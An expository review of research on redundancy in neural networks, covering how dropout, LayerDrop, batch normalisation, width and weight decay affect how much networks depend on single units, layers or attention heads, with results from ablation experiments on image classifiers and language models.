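In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) measured redundancy in terms of information and then removed units from the same networks. The networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons each and performed one of two very simple tasks. In the COPY task, the network repeats its first input and ignores the second. In the XOR task, it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so neither input alone helps predict the answer.

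Proca and colleagues' measure divides the information that a set of neurons carries into parts. Information is redundant if several neurons each provide it separately, and synergistic if it is available only from the neurons together. For example, two neurons that each hold a copy of the answer carry redundant information, but if one neuron holds the first XOR input and another holds the second, their information about the answer is entirely synergistic. There is no agreed way to calculate these quantities, so they repeated the analysis with two definitions of redundancy.

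Twenty networks were trained for each condition, at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. On the COPY task, it also reduced the amount of unneeded information about the input that the networks kept. This fits the theoretical prediction that dropout favours copies of important signals over weaker signals.

Proca and colleagues removed neurons from networks trained with dropout on two tasks, COPY and XOR. The COPY networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone, even when the most synergistic neurons were removed first. The XOR networks tolerated losing their least synergistic neurons but still failed quickly without the most synergistic ones.

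In principle, a network could protect an XOR calculation by copying the whole group of neurons that performs it, like the small conspiracies in Srivastava and colleagues' analogy. But this takes more units than copying a single signal, because at a dropout rate of 0.5 all three neurons in a group of three are present only one time in eight. A network with more measured redundancy may therefore still depend on particular units for the parts of the task that combine information.

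The falling feature counts in Bereska and colleagues' experiments were weak evidence of copying, partly because accuracy fell too. *Superposition and Dropout*, a post about a toy model that compresses features, controls for worse performance. Dropout reduced superposition and worsened performance in the toy model. A second model, trained without dropout only until it matched the first model's poor performance, had much more superposition. Poorer learning alone therefore doesn't explain the difference in the toy model. However, this result doesn't show how many units carried each remaining feature.

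### Spreading class information in a larger image network

MNIST is easy, and a network with 64 units per layer can have a lot of spare capacity on it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested a harder task in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They used AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, trained to sort 1.6 million photographs into 365 kinds of place. They removed one unit at a time and recorded the largest fall in accuracy on any single class.

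In the baseline network, removing a unit from the fifth convolutional layer barely changed overall accuracy. But for more than half of those units, removal reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. The unit that responded to beds, for example, mattered for recognising bedrooms and youth hostels.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a version of the network that dropped half of the fifth layer's units at random in each training step. Removing any one unit from that layer now reduced accuracy on its most affected class by much less. No single unit was very important to any class, so information about each class must have been spread over more units.

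The number of interpretable units in the layer also fell sharply. Zhou and colleagues counted a unit as interpretable if the image regions that activated it matched a concept that people had labelled, such as a bed. The fall is evidence against dropout making clean copies of units, at least in this layer. If dropout had made three copies of a bed detector, each copy should still have matched that concept, so copying would have reduced the number of different concepts but not necessarily the number of interpretable units. The fall fits better with mixing, in which each unit carries parts of several signals, as in the linear networks that Mianjy and colleagues analysed.

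Mixing alone doesn't make a layer redundant, as those linear networks showed. Testing whether this layer was redundant would have required removing groups of units from both the dropout network and the baseline, then comparing the damage. Zhou and colleagues report removing groups only from the baseline, where taking out the ten most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40%.

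The extra dropout also lowered accuracy by 2%. In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, removing single units did more damage to individual classes than before. So dropout in one layer partly shifted the dependence on single units to the layer below. The baseline already used dropout in two later layers, so the experiment shows only the effect of adding dropout to one more layer.

### Transformers with removable layers

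In *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, Wang and Tu (2020) removed whole sub-layers, rather than single units, from transformers they had trained to translate English into German on 4.6 million sentence pairs. A sub-layer is either a set of attention heads or an MLP. Each model had 30 sub-layers, of which 12 processed the English sentence and 18 produced the German one. They replaced the output of one sub-layer at a time with zeros and measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one.

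| Dropout rate in training | BLEU of the intact model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.58 |
| 0.1 | 27.56 |
| 0.3 | 27.43 |
| 0.5 | 25.72 |

In general, the higher the dropout rate, the more sub-layers researchers could remove individually with little damage. They suggest that dropout leaves several components able to do the same job.

The models also differ in quality, which complicates the comparison because a model that translates badly may get worse by less when a part is removed. But quality alone is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because BLEU rises and then falls as the dropout rate increases, while the number of removable sub-layers generally keeps rising. The models with rates of 0 and 0.5 have similar scores, but probably for different reasons, since the model without dropout may overfit and the one with a rate of 0.5 may learn too little. Wang and Tu also report only one model for each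 rate, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Removing sub-layers one at a time also doesn't distinguish redundant sub-layers from idle ones. Wang and Tu address this in their standard model, which had a dropout rate of 0.1. They could remove three or four of its sub-layers together without loss, but removing more did significant harm, even though several of those sub-layers had seemed unimportant individually. This is a sign that some were redundant rather than idle. They didn't repeat the test at the other rates, so the additional removable sub-layers at 0.3 and 0.5 might be redundant or idle.

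A new model trained from scratch without the seven least important sub-layers scored 27.60, against 27.56 for the standard model. On English to French, the smaller model was slightly worse, at 40.40 against 40.75. The full models had therefore come to rely on some sub-layers that the task hardly required.

Ordinary dropout switches off individual units, so a whole sub-layer almost never disappears during training. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) introduced LayerDrop, which skips whole layers at random during training, usually with probability 0.2 for each layer. After training, Fan et al. permanently deleted layers, usually every second one.

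The clearest removal test used a 16-layer language model trained with LayerDrop on Wikipedia articles. With eight layers deleted and no further training, the model had a perplexity of 20.78 on held-out text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. Further training lowered the perplexity only to 20.56, so the remaining layers already worked well together. The pruned model also did better than a model of the same reduced depth trained from scratch. Models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after similar deletions.

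LayerDrop clearly makes layers removable, but it is less clear that the training rate limits how many can be removed. In a 16-layer model trained at a rate of 0.2, an average of 3.2 layers are missing in each training step, and half or more are missing in only about 0.7% of steps. Fan and colleagues nevertheless found that models tolerated heavier pruning than their training rate would suggest. Higher rates still helped for removing many layers, and they recommend a rate of 0.5 for very small models. This pattern is closer to a gradual loss of performance than to the sharp limit in the copying argument.

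Removing every second layer worked about as well as more elaborate ways of choosing which layers to remove, but removing the first or last half of the model was particularly harmful. Neighbouring layers may do more similar work than distant ones, so a layer's neighbours can compensate when it is removed. Training with random skipping would encourage this, because it usually leaves gaps of one or two layers and very rarely removes eight in a row.

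Layers still differed in importance after training with LayerDrop. The first and last layers of the language model mattered most. Wang and Tu trained a translation model with LayerDrop and also found clear differences in importance between its sub-layers.

Results on RoBERTa, a model that learns to fill in missing words, are more mixed and less informative about redundancy. Fan and colleagues cut a 12-layer version to six or three layers and then fine-tuned it on four language-understanding tests. The pruned models scored higher than models of the same size trained from scratch on the same text in five of eight comparisons, and lower in three. The largest gap was on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the three-layer pruned model scored 75.1 and the one trained from scratch scored 79.4. All of these scores also reflect what the remaining layers learned during fine-tuning.

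### Language models with and without dropout

The experiments so far mostly repeat the same training examples many times, and dropout can reduce overfitting in such cases. Language models often see each piece of text only once during pretraining, the long first stage of training, so they have less opportunity to overfit. In this setting, BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), which predict the next token, score higher without dropout on language modelling and on tests of grammar, question answering and inference between sentences. Using dropout only early in training also gives worse results than using none.

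Model editing, which changes a trained model's answer about a particular fact, provides indirect evidence about redundancy in the same models. MEND, which uses gradients to calculate a change to the weights, works better on models trained without dropout. ReFT, which adjusts the model's internal activations instead of its weights, works equally well on models trained with or without dropout.

This pattern could arise because dropout makes a model store a fact in several places. MEND might then change one copy while the others continue to produce the old answer, whereas an adjustment to the activations could act after the copies' outputs have combined. But editing success doesn't measure how many copies exist, and dropout might make MEND less effective in another way, such as by changing the gradients it uses. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to find the supposed copies and remove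 them one at a time and together.

Arora suggested in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts from a forum for AI safety researchers, that dropout is responsible for backup attention heads. He mentioned GPT-Neo, an open model about the same size as GPT-2 small, which he recalled had been trained without dropout.

Arthur Conmy replied with a small test of this idea. He gave GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten again, so that the model could predict the second half by copying the first. Four heads in one layer attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Removing one of these heads made the predictions worse, while removing any of the other three made them better. Once the first head was gone, however, removing the other three made the predictions worse, as would be expected if they were backups for it.

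Conmy's impression was that compensation still occurs without dropout, but to a lesser extent. McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. The claim that compensation is weaker without dropout has less support, because it relies on comparing models that differ in more than dropout. Arora himself describes GPT-Neo as very unusual for its size, so a weaker effect there could have many causes.

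No published experiment appears to have measured backup behaviour in language models that differ only in their dropout rate. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run on small models. Researchers could train several pairs of models, giving both models in each pair the same starting weights and the same text in the same order, but using dropout in only one. In each model, they would find the attention heads mainly responsible for a task, remove them, and measure how much the other heads' contributions grow.

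Gong and colleagues have shown that this last step can find backups. They removed the three main heads from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 by how much each head's contribution grew. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When they instead ranked the heads by the damage from removing each one from the intact model, the figure was only 60%, compared with 50% expected by chance. A comparison of dropout rates that relied on single removals would therefore miss many backups.

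## Whether networks that generalize well rely less on single units

Even networks trained without dropout differ in how well they withstand the loss of units. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* reports that the more robust networks tend to generalize better, meaning they do better on examples they didn't see in training. The "single directions" in the title are mostly single units, and each feature map of an image network counts as one unit. If this link holds generally, redundancy might come with good training, and better models would have more of it.

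### Why memorising might take more units

A network can get its training labels right by finding patterns that many images share, or by memorising the label of each image. Memorised labels take more information to describe, so the DeepMind researchers reasoned that a memorising network should use more of its capacity, and therefore more of its units, than one that finds patterns. Removing a random unit would then be more likely to damage something the memorising network needs.

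Suppose two networks have 100 units each. One uses 80 of them to memorise, and the other uses 20 to represent a pattern. If we remove ten units at random from each, the memorising network loses on average eight of the units it uses, while the other loses two.

The pattern-finding network does better here because 80 of its units are idle, not because its units are redundant. Each of the other 20 could still be indispensable. Idle units alone give fairly weak protection, since ten random removals would miss all 20 working units only about 10% of the time. A network that reliably keeps its accuracy after losing many random units must therefore have very few working units or some redundancy among them.

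Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained 35 networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the third layer was mostly idle while the fourth was redundant. The third layer had 250 neurons, of which only about 70 were active. Removing all the others had a negligible effect, but removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything. In the fourth layer, which had 500 neurons, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones to have the same effect, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

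### Networks that memorise fail sooner

The DeepMind researchers tested their argument on three networks: one with two hidden layers for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They shuffled the labels of a chosen fraction of the training images, so a network could learn those labels only by memorising them.

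As in their dropout experiment, they then removed units in random orders and recorded accuracy on the training images. They used training images because no network can predict shuffled labels for new images. In the MNIST network they removed units from every layer, and in the two larger networks only from the last three layers.

All three networks lost accuracy sooner if they had trained on shuffled labels. The effect didn't always grow with the fraction of labels shuffled, so robustness is at best a rough measure of how much a network has memorised.

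Removing units tests only directions that line up with individual units. The researchers therefore also added random noise to all the units at once in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, scaled to how much each unit normally varies. The memorising networks were again clearly more sensitive, so their fragility does not depend only on how information lines up with individual units.

### How many units one answer depends on

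These curves describe accuracy over a whole set of images. They don't show how many units any one answer depends on. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured this directly in a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled training images, they searched for the unit that mattered most to that image and least to others, removed it, and repeated this until the answer changed. (In fully connected layers they removed single weights instead of units.)

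Changing the network's answer required removing an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For more than 90% of the memorised images, removing fewer than ten units was enough. Because the search removed one unit at a time, it might have missed smaller sets that would also change the answer.

This suggests a second reason why memorising networks fail sooner. A network that stores thousands of separate answers may use nearly all of its units while each answer depends on only a few. In terms of votes, the memorised answers have narrower margins. The result also suggests that many answers of both kinds are overdetermined to some degree, since on average they survived the loss of several units chosen to do the most damage. But this is only an average, and removing a single unit may have been enough to change the answer for some images.

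Maini and colleagues found a quite different result for whole layers. They reset one layer to its untrained state, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the memorised wrong labels, although the retraining had not included those images. The other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels. An answer can therefore depend on few units without depending on any particular layer. However, retraining lets the layer adapt to the rest of the network, so this is a weaker test of redundancy than deleting the layer.

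### Networks trained on the same true labels

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so the DeepMind researchers also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five networks that generalized best withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalized worst.

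To compare all 200 networks, the researchers measured the area under each one's cumulative ablation curve. A network that stays at 100% accuracy until half of its units are gone and then drops to zero has an area of 0.5. Networks with a larger area tended to generalize better, but the results formed separate clusters rather than a smooth line. The researchers thought this might be because training could reach only a limited variety of solutions. The correlation also appeared within clusters.

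The relationship was closest in a sweep over 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples in each training step), with two networks for each. The rank correlation between the area and accuracy on new images was 0.914, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This made the area a fairly good guide for choosing settings. Among 48 combinations picked at random, the one with the largest area had the highest accuracy 13% of the time and was in the top five 83% of the time. On average, its accuracy was 1 percentage point below the best of the 48.

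Robustness also changed during training. In an MNIST network, the area began to fall at about the time when the losses on training images and new images started to diverge, the usual sign of overfitting.

These correlations make the area useful for prediction, but they don't show that redundancy causes generalization. Learning rate and batch size could affect each separately. The paper connects its result to flat minima, solutions where small changes to the parameters hardly change the loss. Some training settings may lead to flatter solutions that generalize better and tolerate more damage. Even this link is uncertain, because sharp minima can generalize well too, as the paper notes.

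More redundancy doesn't always seem to improve generalization. Among Wang and Tu's translation models, the one with the most dropout had more removable sub-layers than the standard model but translated worse. This doesn't rule out a benefit from redundancy, because those sub-layers may have been idle and heavy dropout can harm a model in other ways.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, common in image networks, keeps the values inside a network on a similar scale. It takes each unit's values over a batch of training examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit's values on four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, they become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another, so units can still have different scales. After training, it uses stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics.

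In the DeepMind experiments, CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to having units removed than networks trained without it. A plausible reason is that without normalisation, a few units can develop much larger activations than the rest and dominate the next layer. Batch normalisation makes this harder, but the network can still learn to scale a unit back up.

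Here the researchers changed one part of the design and kept the data the same, so this is better evidence of causation than the sweep. However, it is evidence only of what causes robustness. Batch normalisation usually improves generalization too, but it may do so through a different mechanism.

A comparison by Zhou and colleagues partly separates generalization from reliance on single units. When they added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, its accuracy on new images stayed about the same, but removing a single unit did less damage to the class that unit affected most.

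### Selective units and important units

If a unit responds strongly to one class and weakly to all others, it is natural to assume that the network needs it to recognise that class. The DeepMind researchers tested this with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

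A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

Batch normalisation lowered the selectivity of units but raised their mutual information with the class, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the correct class. A unit with low selectivity can still be informative, because its activation can carry information about many classes without being much stronger for any one of them.

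Amjad and colleagues argued that part of the negative result comes from comparing units in different layers. In most of their networks, later layers were more selective and also appeared more redundant. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, respectively. Two units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units, higher selectivity tends to go with a smaller loss of accuracy, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

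Amjad and colleagues removed many units cumulatively, one layer at a time, because removing a single unit often doesn't reveal the contribution of redundant units. Removing the most selective or informative units first generally did more damage than removing units at random.

Their explanation probably doesn't account for the whole disagreement. The DeepMind researchers calculated the correlation separately for each layer of the CIFAR-10 networks and found that most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, while the later layers showed no relationship. Those networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues' results were less clear with batch normalisation and with sigmoid units, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1.

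### Damage to particular classes

Zhou and colleagues raised a different objection, that overall accuracy can hide severe damage to a few classes. When they removed the unit that responded to beds, accuracy over all 365 kinds of place fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can offset some of that.

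Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Each class had 200 test images, so at least 100 waterfall images went from right to wrong. The unit was necessary for those answers, even though removing it seemed to have little effect on the network's overall performance.

This also helps explain why selectivity predicted importance so poorly. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the class affected most. A selective unit may be crucial for a few inputs instead of mattering slightly for many, as a less selective unit does.

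Most units were dispensable for each class. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class reduced its accuracy by 28% on average, whereas removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units' activations. This usually did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a single unit, so particular classes depended more on individual units than on random mixtures of them.

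In a task with 365 or 1,000 classes, a network could lose its ability to recognise several of them while its ablation curve stayed almost flat. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so a loss of 50 points in one class lowers average accuracy by 5 points, which is much easier to notice. This problem therefore affects the original finding less, since the correlation of 0.914 comes from CIFAR-10. Even so, a flat curve shows accuracy averaged over images and can't show that a particular answer is overdetermined.

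### Training networks to be less selective

Removal tests can't tell us whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because by the end of training the rest of the network has adapted to them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

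A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting.

On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and returned accuracy to about its original level, and still stronger penalties lowered it further. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and the strongest reward on Tiny ImageNet reduced it to about 25%.

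The penalty seems to have reduced selectivity itself, not just spread each selective signal over several units. If it had only spread the signals, a linear combination of those units would still have been selective. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combinations they could find, and these had become less selective too.

This is a causal experiment, but it varies selectivity, not redundancy. Making units less selective could even increase the damage from removing one, because each unit then takes part in recognising more classes. In Mianjy and colleagues' linear networks, mixing signals can spread causal influence evenly across units while leaving every unit indispensable. The gain in accuracy is therefore evidence that networks can generalize well without highly selective units, but not that redundancy helps them do so.

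### Evidence from language models

These results all come from image classifiers that are small by current standards. There seems to be no direct test of the correlation in language models, at least none that is easy to find. Such a test would remove growing shares of units from many models of the same design and check whether the more robust models predict new text better.

The closest available evidence counts against the idea that networks that generalize well rely less on single units. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to their weights. Models trained on more text had lower perplexity before the noise was added, but the same amount of noise raised their perplexity by more. With enough noise, a model trained on more text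 ended up worse than one trained on less.

Springer and colleagues slightly disturbed all the weights instead of removing whole units, so a model could be sensitive to their test and still have redundant units. The result still shows that better language models aren't more robust to every kind of damage. It also shows a gap in the capacity argument. In the image experiments, networks used more capacity to store arbitrary labels, but a language model trained on more text may use more because it has learned more that is useful, so there is more for damage to disrupt. Springer and colleagues' analysis of a simple linear model also links growing sensitivity to learning additional features.

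*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports a smaller result that is closer to the original finding. It examines how medical knowledge in several models depends on their most active neurons. Zeroing the top 1% of these neurons lowered performance by 20%, and zeroing the top 5% lowered it by 62.6%. Fine-tuned models withstood the removal of the top 1% better than the models they were made from. But fine-tuning changes many things besides how well a model generalizes, so this is weak support for a general link between generalizing well and relying less on single units.

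Some work on memorisation does fit the capacity argument. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines language models that have memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems. The components involved in answering correctly appeared to be a subset of those involved in memorising, as we would expect if memorising needs capacity beyond what the general method uses.

This overlap also makes it hard to sort units into memorizing and generalizing ones. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the two behaviors use separable neurons, though only for limited kinds of generalization. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an attempt to force such a separation by letting repeated text change only one set of neurons during training, and all other text change only another set. Removing the first set still harmed predictions on new text, and the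 harm grew as training went on, so the separation had not worked.

Single directions may also be too small a unit of analysis for language models. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes tests on small models that track parity (whether a count is odd or even). A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could read the parity with 98% accuracy in Pythia-160M. Lowering this to 54%, close to chance, required deleting about 140 directions on average. Deleting them reduced the model's performance by 71%, compared with 2.4% for random directions. The model depended on the information, but no single direction held all of it, so little change after removing one direction would have been poor evidence that the model didn't use parity.

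## Experiments that vary network width and the amount of training data

Researchers can test the theoretical prediction that surplus width produces redundancy without dropout by training the same design at several widths and checking what the extra units do. Learning rates, shuffled labels and selectivity penalties can all change how much a network relies on single units, but they don't change how many units it has.

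### Random groups that do a whole layer's job

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers, which feeds directly into the class scores. They kept w randomly chosen units of this layer, set the rest to zero, and measured the error on new images without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random groups of units for each value of w.

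The experiments used a fully connected network with 512 units in each hidden layer to classify MNIST digits as odd or even. They also used Wide-ResNet-28, a convolutional network, with 512 units in the last hidden layer for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 1,024 for CIFAR-100, which has 100. DenseNet40, another convolutional network, gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

Once the groups were large enough, their error followed a simple rule:

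error(w) ≈ e_∞ + c/√w

Here e_∞ is the error of an ensemble that combines the predictions of 20 of the widest networks, and the constant c depends on the task and the design. Quadrupling w halves the second term. If the ensemble gets 4% of images wrong and a group of 128 units gets 6% wrong, a group of 512 should get about 5% wrong, because the excess over the ensemble falls from 2 percentage points to 1.

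Random error also falls as 1/√w when w repeated measurements are averaged, and the rate is the same for keeping more units in the 1/√M argument. Doimo and colleagues therefore suggest that extra units mostly add noisy copies of features the layer already represents. Below a critical group size, the error fell faster than 1/√w, presumably because new units were still adding missing features.

Doimo and colleagues call a group above the critical size a clone. Clones have three signs:

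- With only the group's units, the network still classifies almost all its training images correctly.
- A linear formula can predict the activations of the whole layer from those of the group almost perfectly.
- The small errors in these predictions are almost uncorrelated between units, so the group doesn't seem to have missed any feature that other units share.

The uncorrelated errors are probably better evidence than the 1/√w rule, because it isn't obvious how a classifier's error should scale when noise is averaged out. Averaging n independent readings shrinks the typical size of their noise as 1/√n but its variance as 1/n, and the error might follow either. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work in which error fell as 1/width in networks trained without weight decay, a technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each training step.

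A clone needed roughly 50 units on the MNIST task, 100 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on CIFAR-100, so the widest networks could fit about ten, five and five separate clones.

### Why sufficiency is stronger evidence than a harmless removal

Removing one unit may change nothing simply because that unit was idle. Random groups of units are a much harder test of redundancy. If the CIFAR-10 network relied on only 20 of its 512 units, a random group of 100 would contain about four of them and would usually fail. Even if just one unit were indispensable, a random group of 100 would leave it out 80% of the time. Since random groups of this size usually succeed, the computation must be spread throughout the layer.

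Two clones with no units in common can each perform the layer's function, so neither is necessary. The redundancy is between groups of units, not between single units. A group much smaller than a clone performs badly, so the units within a clone must have partly different functions.

Each class score is a sum over the units of the last layer, so the contributions of clones add up. If five clones contribute equally, removing one lowers their total contribution by a fifth, but the same class usually still has the highest score.

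### When clones form

Clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay, so width alone was not enough to produce them. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the error of the groups no longer followed the 1/√w rule, and the errors in predicting the rest of the layer stayed correlated.

For the groups to be clones, training also had to continue until the network made no errors on its training images. With weight decay, the Wide-ResNet reached this point after about 160 passes through the data. Random groups of 128 and 256 units also reached zero training error over the next 20 passes, while the full network's error on new images fell slightly.

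ImageNet was too hard for clones to form. The widest ResNet50 that Doimo and colleagues trained had 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, four times the usual width, but still got about 8% of its training images wrong. Even groups of 4,096 units could not reconstruct the whole layer as clones did. Doimo's thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), links the critical size to the width at which a complete network can first fit its training data. A harder dataset therefore needs larger clones, so a layer of a given width has room for fewer of them.

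The width of the earlier layers matters too. Widening only the last layer of a narrow Wide-ResNet left its error about the same. But in a DenseNet40 with wider earlier layers and the last layer kept at 128 units, random groups of just 16 units could fit the training data.

These results may not hold for earlier layers, because the last hidden layer of a classifier only has to keep the classes apart, which may take fewer features. The groups were random, so the results also don't show what would happen if someone removed the most important units. The results may not apply to language models either, which have a much larger set of possible outputs and usually don't reach zero training error.

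### Surplus for one task but not for another

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, also took random groups of units from the last hidden layer of image networks, but trained a linear classifier on each group for a new task. They measured how many units they could discard while keeping at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, they could discard 90% of the units when the new task was CIFAR-10 or recognising 37 breeds of pet, 50% for CIFAR-100, but only 20% for recognising 102 kinds of flower.

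The layer had the same units each time, but many were surplus for one task and few for another. This also explains why ResNet50 can look redundant here even though Doimo and colleagues found no clones in it. CIFAR-10 requires much less information than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the new classifier can adapt to whichever units remain. The classifier's success shows that the remaining units contain enough information for the new task, but not that the original network could work with those units alone.

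Redundancy decreased as Nanda and colleagues narrowed the last layer. With only eight units in that layer, the network needed nearly all of them. Varying the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference, which fits the theoretical prediction that dropout adds little in a wide layer whose units already share the computation.

Nanda and colleagues also found that when accuracy fell, most of the drop came from a few classes. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed single units.

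### Separating copies from units the output ignores

Extra width could add copies of existing units or units that have no effect on the output. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, measured two properties that help distinguish these cases. A unit is prunable if removing it hardly changes the network's predictions. It is linearly dependent if its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer. Casper and colleagues call linearly dependent units "redundant", but this definition doesn't depend on how the units affect the output.

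They prove that the two properties can occur separately by constructing examples. Suppose a narrow network has one unit with activation u and an output weight of 1. We can add a second unit in several ways without changing the output:

| Second unit | Output weights of the two units | Can we remove the second unit? | Is it linearly dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of u that the output ignores | 1 and 0 | yes | yes |
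| An unrelated signal that the output ignores | 1 and 0 | yes | no |
| A copy of u that partly cancels the first | 5 and −4 | no: the output becomes 5u | yes |

The copy with a weight of 0 contributes nothing, even though its activation is identical to u, while the copy with a weight of −4 is indispensable. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence of redundancy in the causal sense.

Casper and colleagues trained several image networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. They estimated prunability from the share of units they could remove at random before 20% of the answers changed. They estimated linear dependence by counting how many directions were needed to capture 95% of the variation in a layer's activations.

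With few exceptions, doubling the width more than doubled both the number of prunable units and the number of linearly dependent units. In an untrained network, both numbers should double on average, so training adds to the redundancy. The number of remaining units also grew with width, though it less than doubled, so wider networks used some of their extra units.

The spread of the random starting weights affected which kind of surplus units a network gained with width. Among AlexNets that differed only in this spread, some gained more prunable units as width increased and others gained more linearly dependent ones. Accuracy did not fall with width in either case. So we can't tell from a network's width alone which kind of surplus units it has.

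Dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on these trends. This doesn't contradict the finding that clones need weight decay, because a clone meets a much stricter standard by working on its own, while a linearly dependent unit only has to be predictable from others. Both kinds of surplus also grew with width in networks that memorised random labels, although in one design one kind grew more slowly than the network. Surplus units are therefore not a reliable sign that a network has learned something general.

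Units that can be pruned aren't necessarily idle, because a network can also lose units that contribute to its decisions if those decisions have a wide margin. The random groups of units that Doimo and colleagues tested distinguish these cases better, since a small group could not perform well if most of its units were idle.

### Width in transformers

In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained small language models with 70 to 250 million parameters and MLPs that ranged from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. They then used two measures to count the directions in which the MLP activations vary. The first mainly reflects directions with a lot of variation, and the second also gives weight to directions with little.

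Widening the MLPs in the 130-million-parameter model from 768 to 6,144 units raised the count of strong directions from 14 to 53 and the broader count from 135 to 1,257. Most of the new directions therefore carried little variation. The count of strong directions also changed erratically with width. In the largest model, it was 65 at twice the basic width but 23 at six times the basic width.

If the additional units had been exact copies of existing ones, neither count would have changed. But noisy copies, like the units in clones, could produce a pattern similar to that of weak new features, because the independent noise in each copy adds a direction with little variation. Jha and Reagen did not remove any units, so their results can't show whether the additional units were noisy copies or carried weak new features.

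Counts of dimensions can also make a model look more redundant than it is. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a language model's input. In Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, it found that 90% to 98% of the dimensions were redundant, with the share staying near 98% from 410 million parameters upwards. This doesn't mean that one could delete 98% of the dimensions, because the embeddings may still be spread across all of them. Similarly, a curve that winds through a room can use all three dimensions even though one number is enough to give a position along it.

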